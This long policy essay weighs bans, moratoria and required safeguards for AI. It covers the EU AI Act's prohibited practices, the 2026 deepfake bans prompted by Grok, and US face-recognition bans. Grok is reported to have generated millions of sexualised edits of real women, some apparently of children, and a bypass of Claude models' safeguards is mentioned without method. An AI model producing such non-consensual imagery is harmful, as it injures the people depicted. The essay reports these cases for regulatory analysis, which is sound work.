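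Thierer's most important argument is that nobody sees the harm a ban does. If an AI diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the patient's family may sue and a newspaper may report it, but the people whom a banned tool would have saved never find out. Politicians therefore hear from only one group of victims and will tend to ban too much. Thierer calls this "the hidden cost of saying no", a phrase he borrows from the astronomer Martin Rees.

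Lost economic growth is a strong argument against broad bans. The economist Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, cites 2024 estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth, so halting all AI could be very expensive. But banning nudification apps would give up almost none of that growth. Harms can also go unrecorded. For example, accident statistics won't include workers who stop complaining because a camera reads their faces.

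Thierer also argues that bans prevent learning, because people discover how a technology fails, and how to fix it, mainly by using it. Howell (2024) makes a similar case about generative AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*. She thinks its effects are too uncertain for anyone to manage in advance and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses, ways to redress harm, and insurance.

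In the economic model in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), regulators learn nothing by waiting if harms only become apparent in real use, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. The case for adopting AI faster is even stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

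Real use reveals a system's risks only where it is informative. A chatbot that answers millions of questions will soon reveal its common errors, but a system that might cause one catastrophe in a thousand years will look safe until the catastrophe happens. Society also can't always reverse adoption, for example when a model's weights are free to download. Unlike Gans, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman concluded in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that gradual adoption is best. In their model, society learns about the risks over time.

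Another objection is that a ban locks in an early judgement. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure covers every kind of regulation and a rule that still works needs no update. A better example is Congress's 1958 ban on any food additive shown to cause cancer, however small the risk. Chemists later learned to detect ever smaller traces, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

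Rules that require safeguards can get stuck in the same way. The newsletter *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* complains about the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 US law that has seen little reform even though its drawbacks were obvious early on. The law requires impact assessments rather than forbidding anything, and Kaminski says AI law relies on such assessments too much.

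The EU's list of prohibited AI practices is harder to change than its list of high-risk uses, because amending it normally takes a full legislative process. Lawmakers amended it in 2026, but they were adding a ban. Removing one would probably be harder, since a politician who votes to lift a ban gets blamed if something goes wrong. That difficulty is a good reason to write a review date into any ban that depends on current evidence.

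Critics also warn that bans push customers towards less careful suppliers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody. Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable abilities, in which case anyone with bad intentions could have switched to one of those.

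That order applied to only one company's models, though. A use ban binds every supplier and user in the territory, so an employer can't lawfully avoid a ban on reading workers' emotions by switching suppliers. The objection is much stronger for what people do alone at home with a downloaded model. Bans are easier to enforce against employers, schools and police forces, which have premises, budgets and staff who might report violations.

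Thierer objects that an FDA for algorithms would protect big companies from small ones. His objection also applies to other precautionary rules, because they raise barriers to entry. It is a better argument against licences and required safeguards than against bans, because a large company can spread the cost of assessments and lawyers over many products, while a start-up may have only one. An absolute ban requires no paperwork, but a ban with exceptions also favours large companies, because the companies with the best lawyers will be the ones that qualify.

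Thierer accepts some bans. He supports strict precaution for certain harms, such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and cites autonomous weapons and perhaps some police profiling. He and Kaminski both see value in recalls and liability. They disagree mostly about who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is limited.

### What a pause is worth

A moratorium is meant for situations where evidence is thin. Suppose a new system would produce 10 units of benefit a year but might cause a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Experts agree that the yearly chance of disaster is either 0.1% or 3%, and they think both are equally likely.

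If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 1 unit a year and deployment is worth 9. If it is 3%, the expected loss is 30 and deployment is worth minus 20. The average is minus 5.5, so a permanent ban, worth 0, is better than deploying now. But a government could also pause deployment for a year, pay for a study that determines which chance is correct, and then allow the system only if it is 0.1%.

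| Choice | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 3% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 9 a year | −20 a year | −5.5 a year |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year moratorium, then decide | 9 a year afterwards | 0 | 4.5 a year afterwards |

The moratorium is worth 4.5 units a year once it ends, before subtracting the cost of the study. Over ten years of possible use, that is 45 units (ignoring that people value later benefits less), so even a study costing 20 units would be worth it. Economists call this gain option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, likewise explains that waiting is valuable because the company learns more before it pays a cost it can't recover.

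Even if the study is right only 90% of the time, the moratorium is worth about 3 units a year. If the study is right less than about 69% of the time, the moratorium is worth nothing, because deployment would have a negative expected value even after a reassuring result.

Deploying the system and watching what happens would be a poor substitute for the study. Even if the chance of disaster is 3% a year, there is a 97% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first year. A year without a disaster would therefore lower the probability that the 3% figure is right only from 50% to 49.3%, and it would take 28 such years before deployment looked worthwhile. Gans's case for learning through use fails for this kind of risk, and the study has to rely on laboratory tests, near misses or experience with similar systems.

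A regulator can also compromise between a full pause and a full launch. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then release or withdraw the system based on the trial's results. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. Their model allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. The cap gives the best guaranteed result in this model when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what the company wants.

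A speed limit works well if harm grows in proportion to use. With a tenth of the users, the system in the example might have a tenth of the benefits and put 100 units at risk, so a trial year would have an expected loss of 0.55. But if a single hacker with access could cause the whole disaster, cutting the number of users by nine-tenths might reduce the danger by much less.

### When a pause doesn't help

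A moratorium is pointless if no study can settle the question. After a year, nobody would know whether the chance was 0.1% or 3%, and deployment would still be worth minus 5.5. A moratorium that expires on a fixed date would then allow deployment on the same evidence that justified stopping it. A moratorium that ends only when the provider has met stated conditions is safer. If nobody can describe evidence that would meet those conditions, the government is in effect imposing a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

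The American order of June 2026 did not state the conditions for restoring access. The government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national security finding. Access returned in stages and was complete by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. This was a sensible outcome, but the company's customers had no published test they could have used to judge when access would return.

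A pause doesn't help when the use is wrong in itself. Weighing benefits against harms assumes that enough benefit can make up for the harm, and opponents of social scoring reject that assumption. A moratorium that ends when the scores become accurate would weaken their position, because it implies that accuracy was the only problem.

### Matching the instrument to the obstacle

The best instrument depends on which obstacle remains after the safeguards have been assessed:

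- **The harm is the purpose.** Ban both supply and use, without exceptions.
- **Nobody can do the task validly.** Ban it for decisions that seriously affect people until a provider proves that its system is valid for that decision. If the only problem is missing data that someone could realistically collect, use a moratorium.
- **The use is wrong even when accurate.** Ban it, with exceptions only where the objection doesn't apply. A camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep is very different from one that looks for resentment.
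- **The human check fails.** Require approval, and give it only if the provider shows that its reviewers catch enough planted errors.
- **Nobody can show that the safeguards work.** Use a moratorium if a study could settle the question. Otherwise, allow supervised use on a small scale if any harm would be minor and reversible, and refuse if it could be catastrophic.

If none of these obstacles remains, required safeguards backed by liability should be enough.

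## Writing a ban on a use: the EU's prohibited practices

Lawmakers who choose a ban still have to define what they are banning. If they define it too narrowly, companies will redesign their products to escape it. If they define it too broadly, people will lose useful systems that nobody objected to. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt at such a definition. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited eight practices:

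- manipulating or deceiving people in a way likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, based only on profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
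- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data, such as their face
- live face recognition by police in public places, along with similar ways of identifying people at a distance

The main guide to what the bans mean is *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which the European Commission published two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

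The table breaks three of the bans into their parts. "Supply" covers both placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

| | Social scoring | Emotion recognition | Live face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Supply or use | Supply or use | Use only |
| Purpose | Rating or classifying people over time by their behaviour or characteristics | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Identifying people in public places for law enforcement |
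| Harm element | Worse treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | None | None |
| Exceptions | None listed, but lawful scoring for a specific purpose falls outside the ban | Medical or safety reasons | Three kinds of search, with authorisation |

Where a ban includes a harm element, an authority has to establish it in every case. Under the guidelines, a chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help somebody stop smoking, because it is unlikely to do them significant harm. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions cannot defend itself by showing that significant harm is unlikely.

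### Social scoring

A town may not use an AI system to turn late library returns into a "trustworthiness" score and withdraw benefits from people who score badly, because that punishment is out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example of a banned system. The town may still charge residents for returning books late. A system can also break the rule by using information from an unrelated part of someone's life, as when a life insurer sets premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank.

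The Commission reads several parts of the ban broadly. The ban covers companies as well as governments, and organisations that use a score somebody else produced. It still applies when a human makes the decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important role. Rewards can also fall under the ban, since favouring some people means treating others worse. When an authority investigates, the provider and deployer have to show that the scoring is legitimate.

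But the guidelines still allow many ordinary kinds of scoring. A lender can rate borrowers by their income and debts, and a car insurer can charge more if a device in the car shows that the driver speeds. Police can score people using data from many parts of their lives if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the resulting treatment is proportionate.

Some of the distinctions between banned and permitted uses are very fine. The Commission thinks the ban might cover a system that watches people in a refugee camp to predict who will abscond. But it also says that resettlement decisions can use data about how people behaved in the camp, because those data are relevant. Two reasonable authorities could easily disagree about which description fits a particular system.

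This ban leaves plenty of room for interpretation, although Kaminski and Selbst see leaving little as an advantage of bans. What counts as "unrelated", "unjustified" or "disproportionate" depends on the case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reasonably calls it a "contextual" prohibition.

A provider can therefore sometimes fix a banned system. One of the Commission's examples is a welfare agency that predicts fraud partly from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. If the agency used only data relevant to entitlement, it could probably keep predicting fraud. Scoring citizens' general worth is wrong however well the system works, but much of what Article 5 forbids under this heading is closer to careless or unfair use of data, which safeguards can correct.

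### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

The EU's reasons for this ban include the weak science behind reading feelings from faces and the power that employers and schools have over people. The ban doesn't require harm, and the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the term covers virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. A call centre can't use webcams to detect anger in its staff, and a supermarket can't use cameras to check that its cashiers are happy. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives another example of a banned system, one that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

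The same call centre may analyse its customers' emotions, because they don't work there. A system that detects fatigue or pain is also lawful, since these are physical states, not emotions.

The most important limit is that the Commission applies the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. As Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains, this includes how somebody types, but it doesn't include what they write, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. An employer could therefore have a language model read every email for signs of resentment without breaking this rule, though data protection law might stop it.

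The guidelines leave a serious gap in the ban, because they exclude what is probably the most effective way to read somebody's feelings. They limit the ban to biometric data, which its wording doesn't mention. The Commission took that limit from the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems, to keep the two consistent, and a court could reject it.

The guidelines also allow an employer to use emotion recognition tools for training staff if it doesn't share the results with human resources, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. This exception is sensible enough, but it is hard to find in Article 5, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A company that relies on the training exception is taking a legal risk.

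The Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly and doesn't accept general stress monitoring as a safety measure. But *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) and eight other organisations, calls the health and safety reasons "opaque". It also objects that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition. This second objection is stronger, because a migrant interviewed at a border has even less power to refuse than an employee.

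### Live face recognition by police

The ban on live face recognition has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

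Even then, police need a national law that permits the search, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and notify regulators.

Critics say the exceptions undo the ban. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on adding them. When negotiators agreed on the final text that December, the digital rights campaigner Ella Jakubowska objected that the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live face recognition in public.

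Their best argument is that nobody can search a crowd for one person without scanning everyone in it. If 100,000 people pass through a station while police look for a murder suspect, the exception for the suspect's crime also lets police scan 99,999 other people, who bear almost all of the intrusion. Once a city has bought the cameras and software, extending the list of crimes takes only a change in the law.

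Defenders can reply that EU law had no general ban before Article 5. Police could process biometric data when it was strictly necessary and the law allowed it. Article 5 made prohibition the default, and police can use its exceptions only in countries that pass their own law allowing them. The Bundesnetzagentur gives police use of face recognition cameras in a shopping centre to identify wanted people as an example of a prohibited practice. London's method of scanning a street for anybody on a long list of wanted people would also be hard to fit into the exceptions.

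The defenders are right that the rule restricts the police, because it would forbid most of the crowd scanning that London's police do. But it regulates crowd surveillance more than it forbids it, and the EU has rejected the view that the state should never scan a crowd.

The greater weakness is that the ban covers only live identification. "Live" includes short delays, so police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. But if they record a crowd and identify people the next day, they fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march isn't among the 16 crimes, so identifying marchers live would be illegal. Civil rights groups argued that Hungary's system worked fast enough to count as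 live. If it didn't, Article 5 gave the marchers very little protection.

### How Grok led to a ninth and tenth ban

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked such edits of real people.

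The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act was of little use because its bans on manipulation and exploitation concern systems that influence what people do. A system that makes a fake nude harms the victim, but as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains, it doesn't manipulate her into harmful behaviour.

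EU lawmakers were already working on the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. They added two prohibitions, and negotiators agreed the text on 7 May 2026. It became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One prohibition covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

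The first ban applies to depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, images in which nobody is identifiable, and edits, such as changing the background, that don't make an existing intimate picture more revealing. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations are allowed if they don't expose intimate parts or if the person consents. Doctors may also treat a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency. The ban on child abuse material exempts police investigations and testers who check a system's safeguards.

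Under this definition, the ban that Grok prompted probably wouldn't cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because they showed women in bikinis. The regulation's explanatory text says that the ban does not affect partly nude pictures in which intimate parts aren't visible. Other laws, such as those on privacy and data protection, might cover them.

### A ban and a duty in one article

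The new rules bar providers from supplying two kinds of system. The first is intended to make the forbidden material. The second wasn't made for this, but it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The rule on intended purpose is a true ban, because no filter can make a nudification app lawful. A company can still make a tool for adult performers who want sexual images of themselves, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent, and a checkbox labelled "I have permission" would hardly be enough.

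The rule on foreseeable outcomes in effect requires providers to mitigate them. An image generator with poor safeguards is prohibited, but it becomes lawful once the provider fixes them. The regulation lists suitable measures, including removing such images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and acting on reports of misuse.

Lawmakers could have put this duty among the rules for high-risk systems. Making it a ban was a practical choice, because it then applied a year earlier and carried much larger fines. But the ban also puts a general image generator with a slightly inadequate filter in the same legal category as an app built for abuse, which gives the generator's provider a strong reason to block harmless nudity as well.

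As with every limit on residual risk, it is hard to decide how much risk may remain under this duty. Article 5 now requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the explanatory text also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users made a million attempts a year, a filter that stopped 999 in 1,000 would still let through a thousand fake nudes, and the regulation gives no threshold for deciding whether that is acceptable. If no competitor's filter is better, the provider can argue that it has matched the state of the art, though an authority could still find the reduction insufficient. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines don't help because, as Latvia's central bank points out, they cover only the original eight practices.

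Models that anyone can download are an even harder case. Users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by changing a line or two of code. That is hardly a significant technical modification, so a provider that released such a model today would probably be in breach. If somebody has to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, the original provider has a good defence, and whoever releases the altered version may become responsible for it.

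The rule for deployers is narrower, because they break it only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also doesn't treat someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer, so the ban on use doesn't cover a teenager at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. The Act works mainly by making such tools harder to get, and conduct like the teenager's is left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

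### The complaint about haste

EDRi and its allies accept that the harms are severe, but object to how lawmakers added the bans. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. In their view, lawmakers should have used that process, consulted the people most affected and considered which kind of rule would work best. Lawmakers instead added the bans to a package that was supposed to make technical simplifications. EDRi also suspects that a popular ban made the package's weakening of other protections look better.

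EDRi warns that providers might filter too much and block consensual adult material, sexual health information or security testers' work. It also says that nobody should be liable merely because a third party jailbroke a general-purpose system. The final text partly addresses that concern, since a provider with adequate safeguards isn't liable. The worry about excessive filtering is more convincing, because providers can be fined heavily for blocking too little but not for blocking too much.

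The yearly review both supports and weakens the complaint about haste. The Commission published the first review on 20 May 2026, almost two weeks after negotiators had agreed the new bans. It identified sexual deepfakes as a potential gap in the law, based on a consultation that closed in July 2025 and incidents reported up to May 2025. This evidence was available months before the Grok scandal, and a faster review could have led to a better prepared ban. But the review can't change the law by itself, so the Commission would still have had to propose legislation, and victims would have waited considerably longer.

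### What the first yearly review left out

The European Commission will consider adding a practice to Article 5 only if, at a minimum, the practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights in a way that the existing bans don't cover, and if other EU laws leave a gap.

The Commission received 547 responses to its consultation, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans, and most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove existing ones. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almost half fell outside the AI Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU laws. About 30% deserved closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those, some 760, were relevant to Article 5. The database draws mostly on news reports,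 so it is a better guide to which harms reach the media than to how common they are.

Apart from sexual deepfakes, the Commission found no immediate need for a new ban. Its reasons varied:

- **Malware.** One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought that existing laws on cybersecurity covered the risk.
- **Emotion recognition in migration.** It saw no evidence that treating these systems as high-risk was insufficient.
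- **Addictive design and dark patterns** (interfaces that trick people into choices). It considered the worst cases already banned, and pointed to consumer and platform law for the others.
- **Scams.** The ban on manipulation may cover AI systems intended for fraud if they cause significant financial harm, so it wanted to see how authorities apply that condition.

The Commission's answer on emotion recognition is weak. The rules for high-risk systems hadn't started to apply, so there could be no evidence about whether they protected migrants. By that standard, it could reject any new ban until the alternative had been tried and failed.

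The answer on malware was more reasonable, because EU law already makes it a crime to supply programs designed mainly for attacking computers. But the incidents in the evidence stopped in May 2025, nearly a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A ban on systems *intended* for malware wouldn't have covered that model anyway, since Anthropic built it for general use. To cover it, lawmakers would have needed something like the second rule on deepfakes, which applies when an outcome is foreseeable and the safeguards against it are inadequate.

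Most member states also thought it too early to change the list, because they had no experience of enforcing it.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A nudification business that earns €2 million a year therefore risks at most €140,000 under the AI Act, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. The lower maximum makes sense for a start-up that misjudges a complicated rule, but much less sense for a company whose only product is illegal.

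European law is also hard to enforce against some of these businesses. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the nudification app Clothoff to stop processing Italian users' data. The company was based in the British Virgin Islands, where collecting a European fine would be difficult.

Authorities gained powers to enforce Article 5 only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first bans began to apply. Until then, people could go to court, but no regulator could use powers under the Act against an employer that used AI to read its workers' emotions. In May 2026, member states were still naming the national authorities that would enforce the bans.

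The 2026 regulation gives some of the largest cases to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. It oversees systems built into very large online platforms and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A new case about Grok on X would therefore go to the AI Office rather than a national regulator. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also accept binding promises instead of imposing a fine. If a national authority asks it to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

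No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. Regulators had held their powers for only four months, and the bans on sexual deepfakes had just come into effect, so the lack of fines isn't strong evidence that companies are obeying Article 5 or that regulators are ignoring it.

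## How bans on particular uses have worked

It is too early to judge the effects of the EU's bans, but some American bans are several years older. Cities began banning police face recognition in 2019, and regulators and lawmakers have since restricted face recognition in shops, AI therapy and children's use of chatbots. There is good evidence on how people got around some of these rules, but much less on what the rules achieved.

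### San Francisco and the cities that followed

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. The EU's police rule covers only live scanning, but this ban also covers comparing a crime scene photograph with a database, which is how most American police use the technology. City departments may not obtain, keep, access or use face recognition, or any information obtained from it, so officers can't lawfully ask another force to run a search for them.

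The San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the ban that December because its wording had accidentally outlawed city phones that unlock by recognising their user's face. Departments may now have such devices if they need them for other functions, can't delete the face recognition feature and don't use it. A more important exception lets a department receive face recognition results that it didn't ask for, provided it logs them. In 2024 voters let the police start using other new surveillance tools before the supervisors approve a policy on them, but the ban on face recognition stayed in the ordinance.

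About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. There were no new bans in 2022.

### Asking the force next door

In an investigation for the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) found that police in San Francisco and Austin had got round their bans by asking other agencies for help. San Francisco officers had requested at least five searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

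Austin's ban also covers information obtained from face recognition, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. Austin police nevertheless received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a suburb that subscribes to Clearview AI. The company sells searches of billions of photographs taken from the internet. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches. One Leander officer ran most of them, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other.

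San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, described a subtler method. He said police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' pictures to other forces, which might run the pictures through their own software and send back a name. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". If it did happen, officers could have claimed the exception for results they hadn't requested. The head of a regional intelligence centre told MacMillan that his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match.

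Lawmakers could have foreseen this. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) had already described how police could still get access to the technology through state agencies, federal agencies and private companies. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, a council member called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still benefit from searches by the state of Pennsylvania.

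Only eighteen searches are known in two large cities over several years. This could mean that the bans stopped most searches, or that most searches left no trace. There is no good way to tell which, because investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it.

### Bans that lawmakers weakened or ended

Virginia ended its ban on local police use of face recognition in July 2022, a year after approving it, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). California barred face recognition on police body cameras for three years and let the ban expire at the start of 2023. Vermont kept its ban but added an exception in 2021 for investigating the sexual exploitation of children.

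New Orleans is the fullest test so far of what a weakened ban can still prevent. Its city council voted six to none, with one member absent, to ban face recognition in late 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the council voted four to two to let police request face recognition searches when investigating violent crimes such as murder, rape, kidnapping and robbery, according to KVIA. Homicides had also risen sharply in American cities that never banned face recognition, so the timing was poor evidence that the ban caused the rise in New Orleans.

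The new rule still didn't allow live scanning of the streets, but The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that the police had relied on it for two years. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 facial recognition cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones when someone on a watchlist walked past. At least 34 arrests followed, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The police reported none of them to the council and left them out of the quarterly filings the ordinance requires. Project NOLA's founder told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about the system from the start.

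The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 because they probably broke the ordinance, and then asked the council to loosen it. State police and federal agencies were still receiving alerts from the same cameras, which she fairly called a "double standard" in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She also cited the escape of ten prisoners that May, after which Project NOLA's cameras helped track one of them. The council put off its decision in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

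### Crime and wrongful arrests

Very few researchers have tried to measure how the bans affected crime. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, used records from 293 Massachusetts cities and towns to compare the eight that banned police face recognition with the others, before and after the bans. Reported vandalism rose by about 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people, and no other kind of crime changed significantly.

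Even the vandalism result is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest in common use, and Taliaferro made twelve comparisons. If the bans had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 72% chance of at least one such result. Four of the eight cities also had no record of requesting the state's face searches before their bans, so there may have been no searches for those bans to stop. The thesis also gives conflicting dates for several bans, including two for Springfield that are almost a year apart.

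The thesis doesn't show that bans are harmless, either, because its margin of error for aggravated assault includes an increase of nearly a fifth of the average rate.

Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans. The declines were similar across races and genders. This is the best evidence that the bans did harm. However, most of the bans came in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder also disrupted police work, and the protests helped to bring about many of the bans. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of a ban from the effects of other events in the same city.

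Other studies examine cities that adopted face recognition. One followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that adoption reduced homicide and other serious violence without widening racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes, according to a summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). But Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology increased racial disparity in arrests overall. Both findings can be true, since the first covers only arrests for violent crimes. Following cities over time is the stronger design, but police forces may buy better cameras in the same year as face recognition, which could account for some of the drop in violence.

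The small number of searches is a reason to doubt any large effect. Detroit police ran about 100 in 2023, in a city with thousands of violent crimes a year. Even if every search had identified the right person, most cases would have been unaffected.

No one has measured whether bans prevent wrongful arrests, and doing so would be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of ten documented wrongful arrests in eight states through 2024, two in each of the last three years. The true number is probably higher, because people who are wrongly arrested may never learn that software identified them. With about two known cases a year nationwide, a study of the roughly twenty cities with bans would find almost no cases to count. Nobody can calculate an error rate either, because state and local police don't systematically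 record how many searches they run.

Detroit, where the first known wrongful arrest based on face recognition took place, set strict conditions on the technology instead of banning it. Under a 2024 legal settlement with the man arrested, police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone. They ran 28 searches that year and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The conditions seem to have reduced recorded use almost as much as a ban would have. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't say what it lost by running fewer.

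### Rite Aid

Most city bans on face recognition did not cover private companies. Portland, Oregon, was an exception. In 2020 it barred shops and other businesses open to the public from using the technology. The best-known restriction on a private user came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that would bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years.

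Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Staff built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from blurry camera stills or phone pictures. When the software found a match, its alert usually included instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

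The matches were often implausible. According to the FTC, the system reported more than 900 times in five days that the person in one picture had entered a store, and these reports involved over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

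Rite Aid did not ask its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid also didn't enforce its own rules on picture quality or track false matches, which its training barely mentioned.

A careful company could have avoided most of these failures, which explains why the order let Rite Aid use face recognition again after five years if it tested the system, told people when it added them to a watchlist, and shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks. In the meantime, it had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year, as the FTC explained. The order is more like a suspension than the San Francisco ban, because it is based on the premise that the use is acceptable if a company manages it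 well.

The ban also did not stop any ongoing use, by Rite Aid's account. The company said it had ended what it called a pilot programme more than three years earlier, before the investigation began, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so no one can know whether it would have obeyed the ban for the full five years. The order did not apply to its competitors, and no one has measured whether it made them more careful.

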